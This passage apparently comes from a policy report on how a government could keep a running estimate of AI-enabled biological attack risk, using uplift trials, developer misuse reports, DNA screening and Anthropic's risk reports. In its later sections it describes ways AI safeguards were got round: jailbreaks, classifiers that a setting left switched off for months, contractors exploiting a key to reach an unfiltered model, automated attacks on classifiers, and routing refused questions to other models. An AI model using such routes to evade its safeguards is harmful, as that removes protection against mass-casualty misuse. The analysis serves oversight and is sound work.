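The internet group's result may stay useful for longer than the AI group's, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided. Its 6.6% exceeds Righetti's 0.1% to 4% range for science graduates, but the two figures measure different things, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. The ministry could treat the 6.6% as a reason to reconsider the upper end of that range, but shouldn't use it directly in the model.

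### Two studies with more positive results

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect for biology tasks done on a computer. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background took the written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, and each had AI either throughout or not at all.

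With AI, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices using AI also beat experts on three of the four tests where the two were compared, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite safeguards.

The 4.16 figure describes accuracy on test questions, so the ministry can't multiply its 5% chance of success by it. A large share of the figure may also reflect the models' own knowledge. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so a novice could have done well by copying the answers.

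*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports the second study, which took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the control group succeeded. A second attempt added one success to each group, for totals of four and two. The paper gives the control total as three, which contradicts its own account.

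If AI had no effect and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, at least three of them would end up in the AI group by chance 26% of the time. The researchers call the study a pilot and argue that such work should concentrate on how AI helps people, because adequate statistical power is so hard to achieve. The study did produce useful observations, for example that an earlier version of ChatGPT that could process video repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a running estimate also requires the size of the effect, and ten people are too few to measure it.

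They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. This makes a large absolute gain easier to see but a doubling harder to detect, as Active Site discovered.

Other laboratory evidence is just as limited. Hong and colleagues say that the Los Alamos pilot and the hands-on studies by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both.

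### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Task | AI | Result without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Core steps in making a virus, over eight weeks | Several models of mid-2025 | 6.6% and 5.2% completed them |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer, up to 13 hours | Several models of mid-2025 | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | A common laboratory procedure, about three days | o1, an older model | 1 of 5 and 3 of 5 on the first attempt |

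The first two studies both used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the gap between their results. The difference in tasks is a better explanation. A correct answer from the model nearly completes a task done on a computer, but someone in a laboratory still has most of the work left to do, and a longer project offers more chances to fail.

The Los Alamos result looks more encouraging than Active Site's even though the model was older. The procedure was shorter, and when participants got stuck, a biologist helped them, sometimes with writing a better prompt. Both groups could get this help, but it may have helped people more if their main problem was getting useful answers from the AI. With ten participants, the difference could also be luck.

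Active Site's participants had no such help after their initial training. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, but skill with AI may still matter, because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

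The models' advice was also often wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task, the only one in which the AI group did worse. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported on the participants' transcripts for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They concluded that a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier, because incorrect advice was common. They also found that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those of mid-2025.

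If bad advice caused many of the failures, newer models should help more in the next trial. The transcripts are evidence for a larger effect, but they can't show how many people would have finished if the advice had been correct.

### Whether a result applies outside the trial

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. They sorted nine recurring problems by the kind of validity each one threatens. Internal validity means that the AI caused the difference between the groups. Construct validity means that the task, the AI and the comparison represent what the researchers meant to study. External validity means that the result holds for other people and settings.

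Active Site's trial has strong internal validity. It assigned participants to groups at random. Only four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Participants knew whether they had AI, which could have affected their effort, but a trial of chatbot use can't avoid this.

The trial's construct validity is weaker. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, and the trial ended on 22 August, so the result reflects a changing set of models. The trial also covered only one route to making a virus. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

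The control group used the internet without AI, which suits the ministry's baseline but doesn't show how much a new model adds to the ones people already have. A third group using last year's models would show this. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, one of the trial's researchers says that adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place.

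External validity is hardest to judge, because the errors could go either way. Students paid by the hour may give up sooner than a committed attacker, but they may also be more capable than most of the people in the threat model. A trial of an open-weight model could also understate its eventual effect, since people can keep using the same model for years as they get better at working with AI.

Whoever keeps the estimate also needs to know how each trial was run. Three of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed will probably never be published, and one interviewee complained that developers' reports often don't say whether participants had a day or a week. The ministry should give little weight to a trial that doesn't state the time allowed, the exact models used and the tools the control group could use.

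### Experts and small teams

No published laboratory trial has measured how much AI helps experts. This is a serious gap for any threat model that involves trained people, including Anthropic's CB-2. The effect could be smaller than for non-experts, since experts already know much of what a model can tell them, or larger, since they ask better questions and catch more mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

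Written exercises give some support for the second view. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, access to the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points out of 10 among 50 biology PhDs and by 0.25 among 50 students, although neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists wrote virology protocols that scored 0.64 out of 1 on average with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Reviewers didn't consider even the best plans fully viable. Both trials measured planning, where novices also do well with AI, so they don't show what experts would gain in the lab.

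METR points out that experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the research is new. Testing teams also takes more people, because each team counts as one result. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% would take about 320 teams in each group, or 3,200 people in all if each team has five members. Expert teams would presumably start from a higher success rate, which would reduce the number needed, but detecting a rise from 40% to 60% would still take about 95 teams per group, or 950 experts in all. Smaller trials could measure partial progress instead, but someone would then have to estimate how partial progress relates to finishing.

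### How far the trials lag behind the models

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using models from 2026. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, about 17 months after Active Site's participants started work.

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, according to METR. The METR author proposes running trials about every six months to check whether people are still interpreting benchmark results correctly. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which AI companies or governments can afford, but four people spent more than a year on it. Twice-yearly trials would also work only for models that developers can restrict after release, which excludes open-weight models.

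Active Site intends to repeat its trial, but until then the ministry has to decide how much weight to give the old result. If the ministry multiplies its 5% chance of success by the trial's estimate of 1.32 and assumes that AI changes nothing outside the laboratory, the chance becomes about 7%, with a range of 3% to 12%. The ministry's 15% estimate for its new model without safeguards is above that range, so the trial doesn't support it. To justify 15%, the ministry has to assume that newer models help more than those of mid-2025, or that AI also helps with other parts of an attack.

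The ministry could give each view a weight. Just after the trial, it might have put 90% on the 7% figure and 10% on the 15% figure, for an average of about 8%. If it now thinks the two are equally likely to describe current models, the average rises to 11%, and the yearly probability without safeguards rises from 0.16% to 0.22%. That increase comes entirely from the trial's age and from evidence that models have improved, since nobody has yet measured a larger effect in a laboratory.

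## Deciding what information is needed and who holds it

A new laboratory trial would improve the invented ministry's estimate of the chance of success, but it would not show how many people attempt an attack, how often safeguards fail or what an attacker could do with a recently downloaded model. Other organisations hold that information, and few will think to send it to a health ministry. The ministry therefore needs to list its information requirements, which are the questions its estimate depends on, and record who could answer each one and how often.

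### From numbers to questions

The ministry can ask what would make it change each number in its model, and by how much. Its estimate of the remaining risk, 0.15% a year, assumes 0.02 attempts a year and safeguards that one attacker in four gets past. The risk would be 0.20% if half of attackers got past them. If an open-weight model gave as much help as the restricted one, the restricted model's safeguards would make no difference and the risk would be 0.30%. With 0.08 attempts a year, the risk would be 0.60%. Questions about attempts therefore deserve the most effort, although they are also the hardest to answer.

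The triggers in the last column are invented.

| Question | Number it informs | Who could answer | How often | Answer that would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone trying to use AI for a mass attack? | Attempts per year | AI developers, police | Every three months | One confirmed serious attempt |
| How often do safeguards fail? | Share of attackers who get past them | Developers, outside testers | At each new model or change of safeguards | Testers get past them more than half the time |
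| How much do open-weight models help? | Chance of success, whatever other developers' safeguards do | Independent evaluators | At each major release | One helps as much as the restricted model |
| What can new biological tools do? | Deaths per attack, chance of success | RAND, tool developers | Twice a year | AI agents can operate a freely available tool of high concern |
| Do DNA suppliers check their orders? | Chance of success | DNA-synthesis companies, regulators | Every three months | A large supplier fills test orders without checks |
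| Who can use a suitable laboratory? | Chance of success | Laboratory regulators, operators of automated laboratories | Once a year | Automated laboratories run whole projects for customers nobody has vetted |
| Do attackers want biological weapons? | Attempts per year | Intelligence services, police | Every three months, and after any attack | A well-funded group starts to recruit biologists |

The ministry should fill in the last column before it sees any answers. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports complaints from experts that the field produces test results without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises the US government's AI testing body to work in the same order as the table, first choosing the outcomes that matter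 most, then identifying the capabilities that could lead to them, and only then designing tests.

### Five cases from Anthropic

Developers can see much of what people ask their models, so they are the obvious source of information about attempted misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biological cases. The company believes no other firm had publicly shared evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own platform.

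| Research | What stood out | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible | Planned work at a military institute | Refused the original request; later edited research papers |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | A hidden identity and thousands of messages | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | An account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen customers | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
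| A catalogue of venom compounds | State support, and compounds that could paralyse as well as relieve pain | Helped build the catalogue and a system for designing new compounds |
| Redesigned toxins | An instruction to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports | Helped with the designs and wrote the reports |

Anthropic explains how a case first drew its attention in only one instance, the one involving the mosquito-borne virus. In May 2026 its biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the military institute made the company suspicious enough to investigate. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers later arranged for other companies' models to answer biology questions that Claude would refuse.

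Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases and used what it found to improve its safeguards. It also shared its findings with the other AI companies affected by the platform and with government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days.

The company couldn't tell whether any of this research was hostile. An experiment on how bird flu adapts to mammals could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature or help someone create one. Even the researchers might not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, where most of the thousands of scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

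Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions and does not claim that they intended harm, so the ministry can't count those bans as confirmed attempts to build a weapon. The ministry also can't rely on openly stated intent. Anthropic points out that people who reveal malicious aims are often unsophisticated, so a search for such statements would mostly find the attackers least likely to succeed.

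### What five cases say about frequency

The cases are good evidence that some scientists with links to state institutions want American AI models enough to hide who they are. That is relevant to the ministry's 0.2% figure for state programmes, and the bird flu research is relevant to its figure for laboratory accidents. All five cases involved working scientists, so they give little reason to change the figure of 0.02 attempts a year by lone attackers and very small groups. The cases are also weak evidence of how much AI helps. The bird flu researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that their help was mainly clerical.

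Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so their number doesn't show how often such cases occur. If a developer detects half of all serious cases and publishes a quarter of those, five published cases would imply 40 in total. If it detects 5% and publishes a tenth of those, five would imply 1,000.

As with police records of poisonings, a rise to ten cases in the next report might reflect better detection rather than more misuse, and a fall might mean only that people had switched to another company's model.

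Anthropic also reports a count that is closer to a rate. It searched one month of use linked to the institutions of hostile states and identified about 35 separate research projects, mostly ordinary civilian work. The company doesn't say how many of the 35 it found concerning or how much relevant activity the search could have missed. If Anthropic repeated the search every three months with the same rules, the ministry could still follow the trend.

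The ministry should ask developers how many accounts they examined, how many they investigated and banned, and how much traffic they can't read because a service doesn't keep the messages. It should also ask for the results of tests in which people pose as attackers. If the testers used 200 accounts and the developer noticed 60, its detection rate would be about 30%, and six confirmed cases of real misuse would suggest about 20 in all. Real attackers may be easier or harder to notice than testers, so the estimate of 20 would still need a wide range.

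### Ten attackers among 100 million accounts

Even an excellent detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, ten of whom are attackers. Its detector catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.01% of the other users, or about 10,000 people. A human reviewer then clears 99% of the innocent users it flagged and, by mistake, one of the attackers.

| Invented stage | Innocent users | Attackers | Chance that an account belongs to an attacker |
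|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 million | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| After the detector | 10,000 | 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After human review | 100 | 9 | About 1 in 12 |

An attacker is 10,000 times as likely as an innocent user to set off this detector. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 in 10 million by this likelihood ratio gives odds of 1 in 1,000 that a flagged user is an attacker. The final odds are low because attackers are rare, not because the detector is poor.

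Human review helps most when the reviewer has information the detector lacks, such as where a researcher works. A reviewer who sees only the same messages will often make the same mistakes. At half an hour each, reviewing all 10,000 accounts would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people.

The number of alarms is almost useless as an indicator of how many attackers there are. If the number of attackers doubled, the detector would flag about 10,020 accounts instead of 10,010, while chance alone could easily move the total by 100. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.010% to 0.011%, there would be 1,000 more alarms without any more attackers. The ministry should therefore ask for confirmed cases and treat a rise in alarms as a reason to check whether the detector has changed.

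### What DNA orders can reveal

AI developers rarely see what people do away from the computer. Companies that make DNA to order see one physical step, because customers send them the sequences they want. In synthesis screening, these companies compare each order with sequences of concern and check that the customer is legitimate. Screening is mainly a safeguard, but its records could also help the ministry judge how hard material is to obtain and whether suspicious orders are becoming more common.

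These records are patchy because screening is still largely voluntary. A US Senate bill introduced in February 2026 would require suppliers to screen orders and verify customers. The heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Hindustan Times reported in the autumn that Congress had not passed such a law. Britain surveyed how widely companies follow its screening guidance and plans to decide by mid-2027 whether to make the guidance law, according to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report.

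A fall in suspicious orders might be reassuring, or it might mean that customers have switched to a supplier that doesn't screen orders. To tell the difference, the ministry would need the total number of orders and the share that suppliers screened. It would also need to know why suppliers refused orders, since many unusual requests come from legitimate researchers.

Better AI tools could make a clean record less reassuring. Screening usually looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. Teran notes that analysts worry AI could design a working sequence that resembles nothing on the watchlists, and describes proposals to screen for what a sequence does instead. Test orders can show whether a supplier follows its rules, but a supplier could pass every test and still miss such a sequence.

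### Monitoring new tools and laboratories

GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that developers of language models are few and well known, but many research groups in many countries build biological tools. It also questions whether the computing power used to train a biological tool is a good guide to its risk, so a government that watched only the largest training runs could miss dangerous tools. The ministry doesn't need to follow every tool. The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on tools for biological design, engineering and experimental planning, and gives less attention to those for classification or quality control.

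NTI's horizon scans are regular reviews of AI and biology based on expert interviews and recent developments. In the spring 2026 edition, experts described progress in biological tools as steady refinement. Large biological models still performed poorly on cases unlike their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations. Those findings give the ministry little reason to raise its estimate of deaths per attack.

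Teran also covers cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and carried out 36,000 experiments with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. But experts said that such laboratories could automate only specific procedures, not the range of work a human researcher does, so the trigger in the ministry's table has not been met. Over the next two to five years, experts expect systems that continuously design molecules, test them and learn from the results. These might remove the need for laboratory expertise, which would raise the chance of success much more.

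The scans are useful for spotting changes that nobody thought to measure, but they provide judgments instead of probabilities and go out of date quickly. The interviews for the spring edition ended on 1 April. By 23 April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, so Teran had to add a section about them.

The Global Risk Index is more systematic. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created it by assessing 57 leading biological tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning a follow-up assessment is needed. The index considers what a tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues explain in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*.

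The think tank generally favours assessments based on published research and expert advice over direct tests of each tool. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues call this approach effective and feasible. It lets a small team cover many specialised tools, but the ratings depend on what developers have published and how well the experts understand it.

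The 13 Red tools are 23% of those assessed, not of all biological tools, because the index covers only leading ones. The share could also mislead. If the next edition rated 20 of 100 tools as Red, the share would fall to 20% even though there were seven more tools of high concern. The most useful figure for the ministry would be the number of Red tools that anyone can download, with a note on which part of an attack each could affect.

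RAND is developing a continuously updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory. RAND plans to search the web automatically for new tools and have a language model sort their descriptions before experts review them. A better search will find more tools, including old ones, so the ministry should record each tool's release date as well as the date RAND found it.

### Who can see what

Developers can read many of the messages on their own services, but they rarely have intelligence about the senders and can't follow a user who switches to a downloaded model. Intelligence services may know that someone wants to cause mass casualties, but without the developer's records they don't know what that person asks a chatbot. Independent evaluators can measure a model's abilities only if they have access to it, and they usually can't see how the public uses it. RAND has called for wide cooperation across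 industries, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

Combining records can make weak evidence much stronger. After human review, the invented developer had 100 innocent users and nine attackers left. Suppose two of the innocent users and six of the attackers have also placed a suspicious DNA order. Each of those eight people has a 75% chance of being an attacker, up from about 8%. But if the remaining innocent users were mostly virologists, 20 of them might have placed such orders, and the chance would be only 23%. Matching records also requires companies to share the names of people who have probably done nothing wrong, so it is better done only after a careful review.

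Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit the government announced in October 2026, could bring some of these organisations closer together. It will work with the country's public health, animal health and defence science agencies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute mainly computing credits, model access and technical support rather than cash. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

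This should help scientists combine capable AI with expertise on outbreaks. It doesn't yet fill the ministry's largest gap, because the announcement doesn't mention access to developers' usage logs or to intelligence about attackers. The same funding package includes an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, as Eastern Eye reports in *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The institute is better placed to answer the ministry's questions about safeguards.

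Britain's Biothreats Radar combines government data with public information about human, animal and plant diseases. Fourteen departments and agencies use it, and the UK Government plans to add classified data. Linking it to confirmed cases of AI misuse would let analysts compare an unusual outbreak with earlier warnings. For now, the Radar is more useful for recognising an attack than for estimating how likely one is.

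### Secret inputs and public estimates

Some answers will have to remain secret. Details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker, and a full description of a detector could help people evade it. Disclosing intelligence can also expose the person who supplied it. Anthropic withheld the names of countries and institutions in its five cases partly because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. RAND plans to publish summaries from its observatory and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted governments.

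The ministry can still publish its formula, its public inputs and the headline figure with and without the secret evidence. If public evidence gives 0.15% a year and secret evidence raises it to 0.25%, readers know they have to take the extra 0.1 percentage points on trust. A sudden jump might reveal that the intelligence services had discovered a plot, so the ministry should publish on fixed dates and may sometimes need to delay publishing a change.

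Reviewers with security clearance should be able to rerun the whole calculation and publish their conclusions. When the National Research Council reviewed the American bioterrorism assessment, it found an arithmetic error that readers of the final rankings could not have noticed.

The ministry could also publish a cryptographic hash of its secret inputs with each estimate, so that outsiders can later check that it hadn't rewritten them. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If the ministry releases the file ten years later, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that it matches the published one. A match would prove only that the file was unchanged, but historians could then compare the ministry's assumptions with what attackers had been doing.

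## What remains after safeguards, and how developers report it

In Righetti's published median estimates, the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group is 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with a capable model that has no safeguards, an increase of 0.9 percentage points. To work out how much of that increase remains in practice, the ministry needs to know which routes to AI assistance the safeguards cover, how often they work on those routes, and what unprotected alternatives an attacker has.

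Suppose, using invented percentages, that safeguards stop 90% of the attackers who try to misuse a protected model, and that 20% of attackers can use an open-weight model that helps just as much and has no effective safeguards. Out of 100 attackers, 20 get full help from the open-weight model. Of the other 80, the safeguards stop 72 and 8 get through. AI therefore helps 28 of the 100, and 28% of 0.9 points is about 0.25 points. Adding the baseline brings the total to near 0.40% a year.

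If *u* is the share of attackers with an unprotected alternative and *s* is the share of the rest that safeguards stop, the share of all attackers who get help is *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*).

| Invented case | Attackers who get help | Points that AI adds | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100% | 0.90 | 1.05% |
| Safeguards stop 90%; 20% can use an open-weight model | 28% | 0.25 | 0.40% |
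| Safeguards stop 99%; 20% can use an open-weight model | 21% | 0.19 | 0.34% |
| Safeguards stop 90%; nobody has an open-weight model | 10% | 0.09 | 0.24% |
| Safeguards stop 90%; half can use an open-weight model | 55% | 0.50 | 0.65% |

Cutting the safeguards' failure rate by 90% lowers the risk by less than 0.07 points, because most of the remaining risk comes from people who never encounter the safeguards.

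The 90% has to be a share of attackers, which is easy to confuse with a share of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, 65% of attackers would succeed at least once in ten tries, and the total risk would be about 0.80%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a trick that failed once will often fail again and the developer may close the account. Even so, the ministry should ask testers what share of people eventually got useful help, as well as what share of requests the safeguards blocked.

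### What open-weight models do to the calculation

The example assumes that the open-weight model gives as much help as the protected one. If it gave only half as much, and people who could get past the protected model's safeguards used the protected model instead, AI would add about 0.17 points. So the ministry needs to estimate both how many attackers could run an open-weight model and how far that model lags behind the protected one.

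Safeguards on the best models may mainly delay misuse. Suppose that in the first year nobody has a comparable open-weight model, and the yearly risk is 0.24%. In the second year somebody releases one that 80% of attackers can run, and the risk rises to 0.89%, although the protected model and its safeguards have not changed. An estimate that tracked only the protected model would miss this increase. A year's delay is still very valuable if governments use it to improve DNA screening or vaccines.

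Other developers can also use a protected model to build unprotected competitors by training on its answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic bans this, but acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that it may be speeding up developers who build similarly risky systems without comparable safeguards. Tests of Claude's own safeguards don't measure this effect.

### Anthropic's February report

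Anthropic's risk reports are the clearest public example of a developer maintaining this kind of estimate. Anthropic's policy commits the company to a report every three to six months. The first came out in February 2026 and the second in August. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the reports go further than system cards, the documents that accompany each new model, because they assess the overall level of risk.

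The February report has separate ratings for known and novel weapons, and the arguments for the two are quite different.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Moderately resourced teams, for example with expert members |
| Could the best model help enough? | Possibly; Anthropic couldn't rule it out | No, in Anthropic's judgment |
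| Main reason for the rating | Safeguards | Limits of the model |
| February rating | "Very low but not negligible" | "Low", with substantial uncertainty |

For known weapons, Anthropic ran a trial in which people spent two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was a ratio of 2.8, which corresponds to a score of 70%. The margin of error on the 63% was 13 points, so the true score could easily have been above 70%. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, the more capable model that the report features, but applied the stronger safeguards to it anyway. It kept lighter protections on weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4, whose users scored 42%, because it judged that these models would add little risk even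 if an attacker had full access.

The rating for the stronger models therefore depends on how well their safeguards work. Blocking classifiers, which screen both questions and answers, are the most important. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that making a weapon takes months and that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work on nearly any question without making the answers worse. It had earlier predicted that a publicly known jailbreak of this kind would exist on at most 10–20% of days. As of February, it knew of none since May 2025.

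That prediction is one of the few numbers in the argument, and it is less reassuring than it looks, because if a jailbreak exists on one day in ten, a patient attacker with a six-month project has about 18 days to use it. The actual record since May 2025 matters more, and it was much better than the prediction. Anthropic also pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak and had more than 100 people a month looking for them. They and other outside testers found some, and Anthropic had fixed all except the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped.

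In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi (2026) disputes the assumption about sustained help. He argues that an attacker might be stuck on only one or two problems, so a single good answer could be enough. Anthropic says it would be less confident in its safeguards if short conversations turned out to give substantial help.

The February rating for novel weapons rests on what Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do. The model did well on some tests, scoring 0.60 in creative biology, where people with PhDs scored 0.14, and passing the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks. But when experts used it to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, the protocols contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would count against dangerous capability. Specialists who questioned the model found it quick at summarising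 papers and producing ideas but bad at telling good ideas from implausible ones.

Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to cover everything a team trying to develop a novel weapon might ask, partly because blocking so many biology questions would delay useful research. If its judgment of the model was wrong, its safeguards would provide much less protection against novel weapons than against known ones.

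### Eleven months without filters

The February report lists eight ways an attacker might get sustained help with a known weapon. They include using public jailbreaks, finding or buying a private one, abusing an exemption meant for trusted researchers, and stealing the model. Anthropic redacted one entry. The analysis also missed a route, which came to light later.

AI companies pay large numbers of people to talk to their models and rate the answers, which the companies use in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic on its platforms for this work. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have let anyone notice. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that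 many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers that CB-1 describes.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people were paid to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

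This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it has gaps. By the three-over-*n* rule, finding nothing in 30 transcripts is compatible with up to about 10% of the 378, or nearly 40, being concerning. A real attacker could also hide easily in an exercise in attacking the model, and Anthropic says that someone could probably have got themselves hired for one. Finally, the search could find only what Claude Sonnet 5 classified as harmful.

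Although the review found no misuse, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". That was the right direction, because the estimate concerns what could have happened, and one group of people had faced no classifiers at all. Anthropic also concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely.

The ministry can include that second point in its calculation. Suppose it had assumed that 10% of attackers get past a protected model's safeguards, but now thinks there is a 20% chance of another undiscovered gap that would let half of them through. The expected share of attackers who get through rises to 18%, and the total risk in the main example rises from 0.40% to about 0.46%, even though there is no new model and no known misuse.

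The gap also shows why the access routes matter as much as the test results. If classifiers stop 99% of attackers on the routes they cover, but 5% of attackers can reach an uncovered route, about 6% get through. A tester who tried only the covered routes would report 1%. Anthropic was already sending identical test questions through its own service and two cloud providers to confirm that all three blocked the same content, but the gap on the contractor platforms remained until April.

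In a smaller incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Zvi objects mainly to the duration and scale of such mistakes, and he suggests that people who claim to have bypassed the classifiers may have found a route that had none.

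### The August ratings

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, says the ratings rose for two of the four original threat models, known weapons and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions). No rating was above "low". The ministry therefore sees the same August rating for known and novel weapons, even though the rating for known weapons depends mainly on safeguards and the rating for novel weapons on what models can't yet do.

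The August report also gives probabilities for novel weapons, which Zvi quotes. Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for one actor. Zvi reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such actors.

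Publishing these inputs was an improvement because outsiders can now dispute them. Zvi thinks several are too low. He points out that Anthropic believes the first step is probably already happening, given credible evidence of secret state programmes, and that accidental releases have happened before. Changing the inputs can make a large difference to the estimate. Ten actors with a 1% to 10% chance each give 0.1 to 1 expected attempts. If three programmes already existed, the range for the whole sequence would be roughly 1 in 670 to 1 in 17 per decade.

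The biological case could still be more formal in other respects. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) observes that the August report sets out its misalignment argument more formally than its argument about chemical and biological weapons.

The safeguards have also kept changing. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked many ordinary biology requests. It then retrained the classifier to allow far more harmless requests and, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, checked that it would still generally block harmful and dual-use research. A change like this could raise the remaining risk slightly or leave it unchanged. The ministry should record both the model version and the safeguard version, because a test of the old classifier is weak evidence about the new one.

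In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system for attacking the company's own biological classifiers. Anthropic compared the system with the best human entries from its paid competitions, across eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the humans in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one to two days, while the competitions had run for weeks or months.

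This weakens part of the February argument, in which Anthropic took some reassurance from how few jailbreaks its outside testers had found. The testers had evidently missed better attacks. If Anthropic fixes what its system finds, its safeguards should improve, but other people can automate attacks too. Until outside testers have tried the improved classifiers, a cautious keeper of the estimate might lower the invented 90% to 80%, which would raise the total from 0.40% to about 0.47%. Anthropic says it can't promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

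### What "low" means

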